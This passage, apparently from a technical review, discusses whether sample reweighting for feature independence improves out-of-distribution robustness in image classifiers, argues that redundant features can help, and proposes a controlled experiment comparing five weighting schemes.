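E[c · a · zⱼ],

where c is 1 for the unit's own class and −1 for the other, and a is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classes are equally common and zⱼ averages 0.5. If the unit is active for every example of its own class and none of the other, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its weight for the background grows. A linear unit learns from both classes, and the contributions of 0.25 and −0.25 cancel.

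The background does little harm in training, but in the test data its values lie between −1 and 0. This lowers the input to these units and can switch them off even when the core features are unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss approaches zero while the loss after the shift does not. They also prove that linear networks hardly learn the background.

Sample weights can't solve this problem, because the background is already independent of the label and the core features. They also can't make the core features independent of one another, since every core feature has the same sign as the label in every example.

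Defenders of independence can point out that the test uses background values that never occur in training, and the theory of Xu and colleagues excludes such values. The evidence from deep networks is also less direct. Zhang and colleagues added red pixels unrelated to the label around CIFAR-10 images, and visualisations of the learned features showed clear changes in colour. This suggests that the network learned the irrelevant colour but doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose under shift.

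They conjecture that diverse pretraining helps by making irrelevant features linear in the representation, without removing them, so that a later classifier could ignore them more easily. Their evidence for this is preliminary.

### Why redundancy can help

Another objection is that dependence between features can make a predictor more robust. A network that recognises a dog by its ears, muzzle and tail can still recognise it when a fence hides the tail. These features are statistically dependent because they usually occur together, so a penalty for dependence makes the network less likely to keep all three.

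Even redundant spurious features can help. Suppose nine features each agree with a two-valued label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If three of them later reverse and agree only 10% of the time, a classifier that relies on one randomly chosen feature is right 63% of the time on average, while a majority vote of all nine is right 91% of the time.

Any two of these features agree in 82% of the training examples, compared with 50% if they were independent. Weights that made all nine mutually independent would reduce the effective sample size to about 3% of the data.

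The vote helps only if the links break separately. If all nine features reverse, the vote is right about 0.1% of the time. Real changes often affect many features at once, as when snow changes the ground, the light and the trees. The nine features are also independent among examples with the same label, so a method that requires only this kind of independence wouldn't penalise their redundancy.

EoA's success on *NICO++* fits the case for redundancy, since different networks may rely on different features, but combining networks also reduces random errors. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, give another reason to doubt that features should have equal variances and no correlations. They saved a ResNet-18 at many points during training on CIFAR-10. The more unevenly its features varied across directions, the more accurate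 it was under shift, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This may only mean that both increased during training. Feature size had a correlation of −0.91 with the same accuracy, so many properties that change steadily during training could appear to predict robustness.

### An experiment that would isolate independence

To find out whether independence itself helps, researchers could train the same network on the same images with five kinds of sample weights:

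- equal weights, as in ERM;
- weights that remove only linear correlations;
- weights that use random cosines and the correct covariance formula;
- the cosine weights, shuffled among images with the same label;
- weights calculated from known background labels, which show how much reweighting can achieve.

The linear and cosine weights should have the same effective sample size, which researchers could arrange by adjusting the penalty on large weights. Otherwise, one version might do better only because its weights are less uneven. Researchers should also try the same number of settings for each version and choose among them without using the test domains.

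The number of runs needed to detect a difference depends on the random variation between runs. With StableNet's standard deviation of 1.25 points on PACS, about 25 runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the usual 5% significance level. With the standard deviation of 6.4 points that *WILDS* found on tissue images, it would take more than 600 runs per version.

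Researchers should measure dependence before and after weighting, using newly drawn random functions and all the training images. They should also check how well the background alone predicts the label in the weighted data. Digits on chosen backgrounds would suit this test because researchers can adjust the strength of the spurious link between background and label. A second test set with new image styles but the same correlations would show whether the weights also help where the theory gives no reason to expect them to.

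If the gains come from removing nonlinear dependence, the cosine weights should outperform both the linear and the shuffled weights, and their advantage should grow as the spurious link gets stronger.
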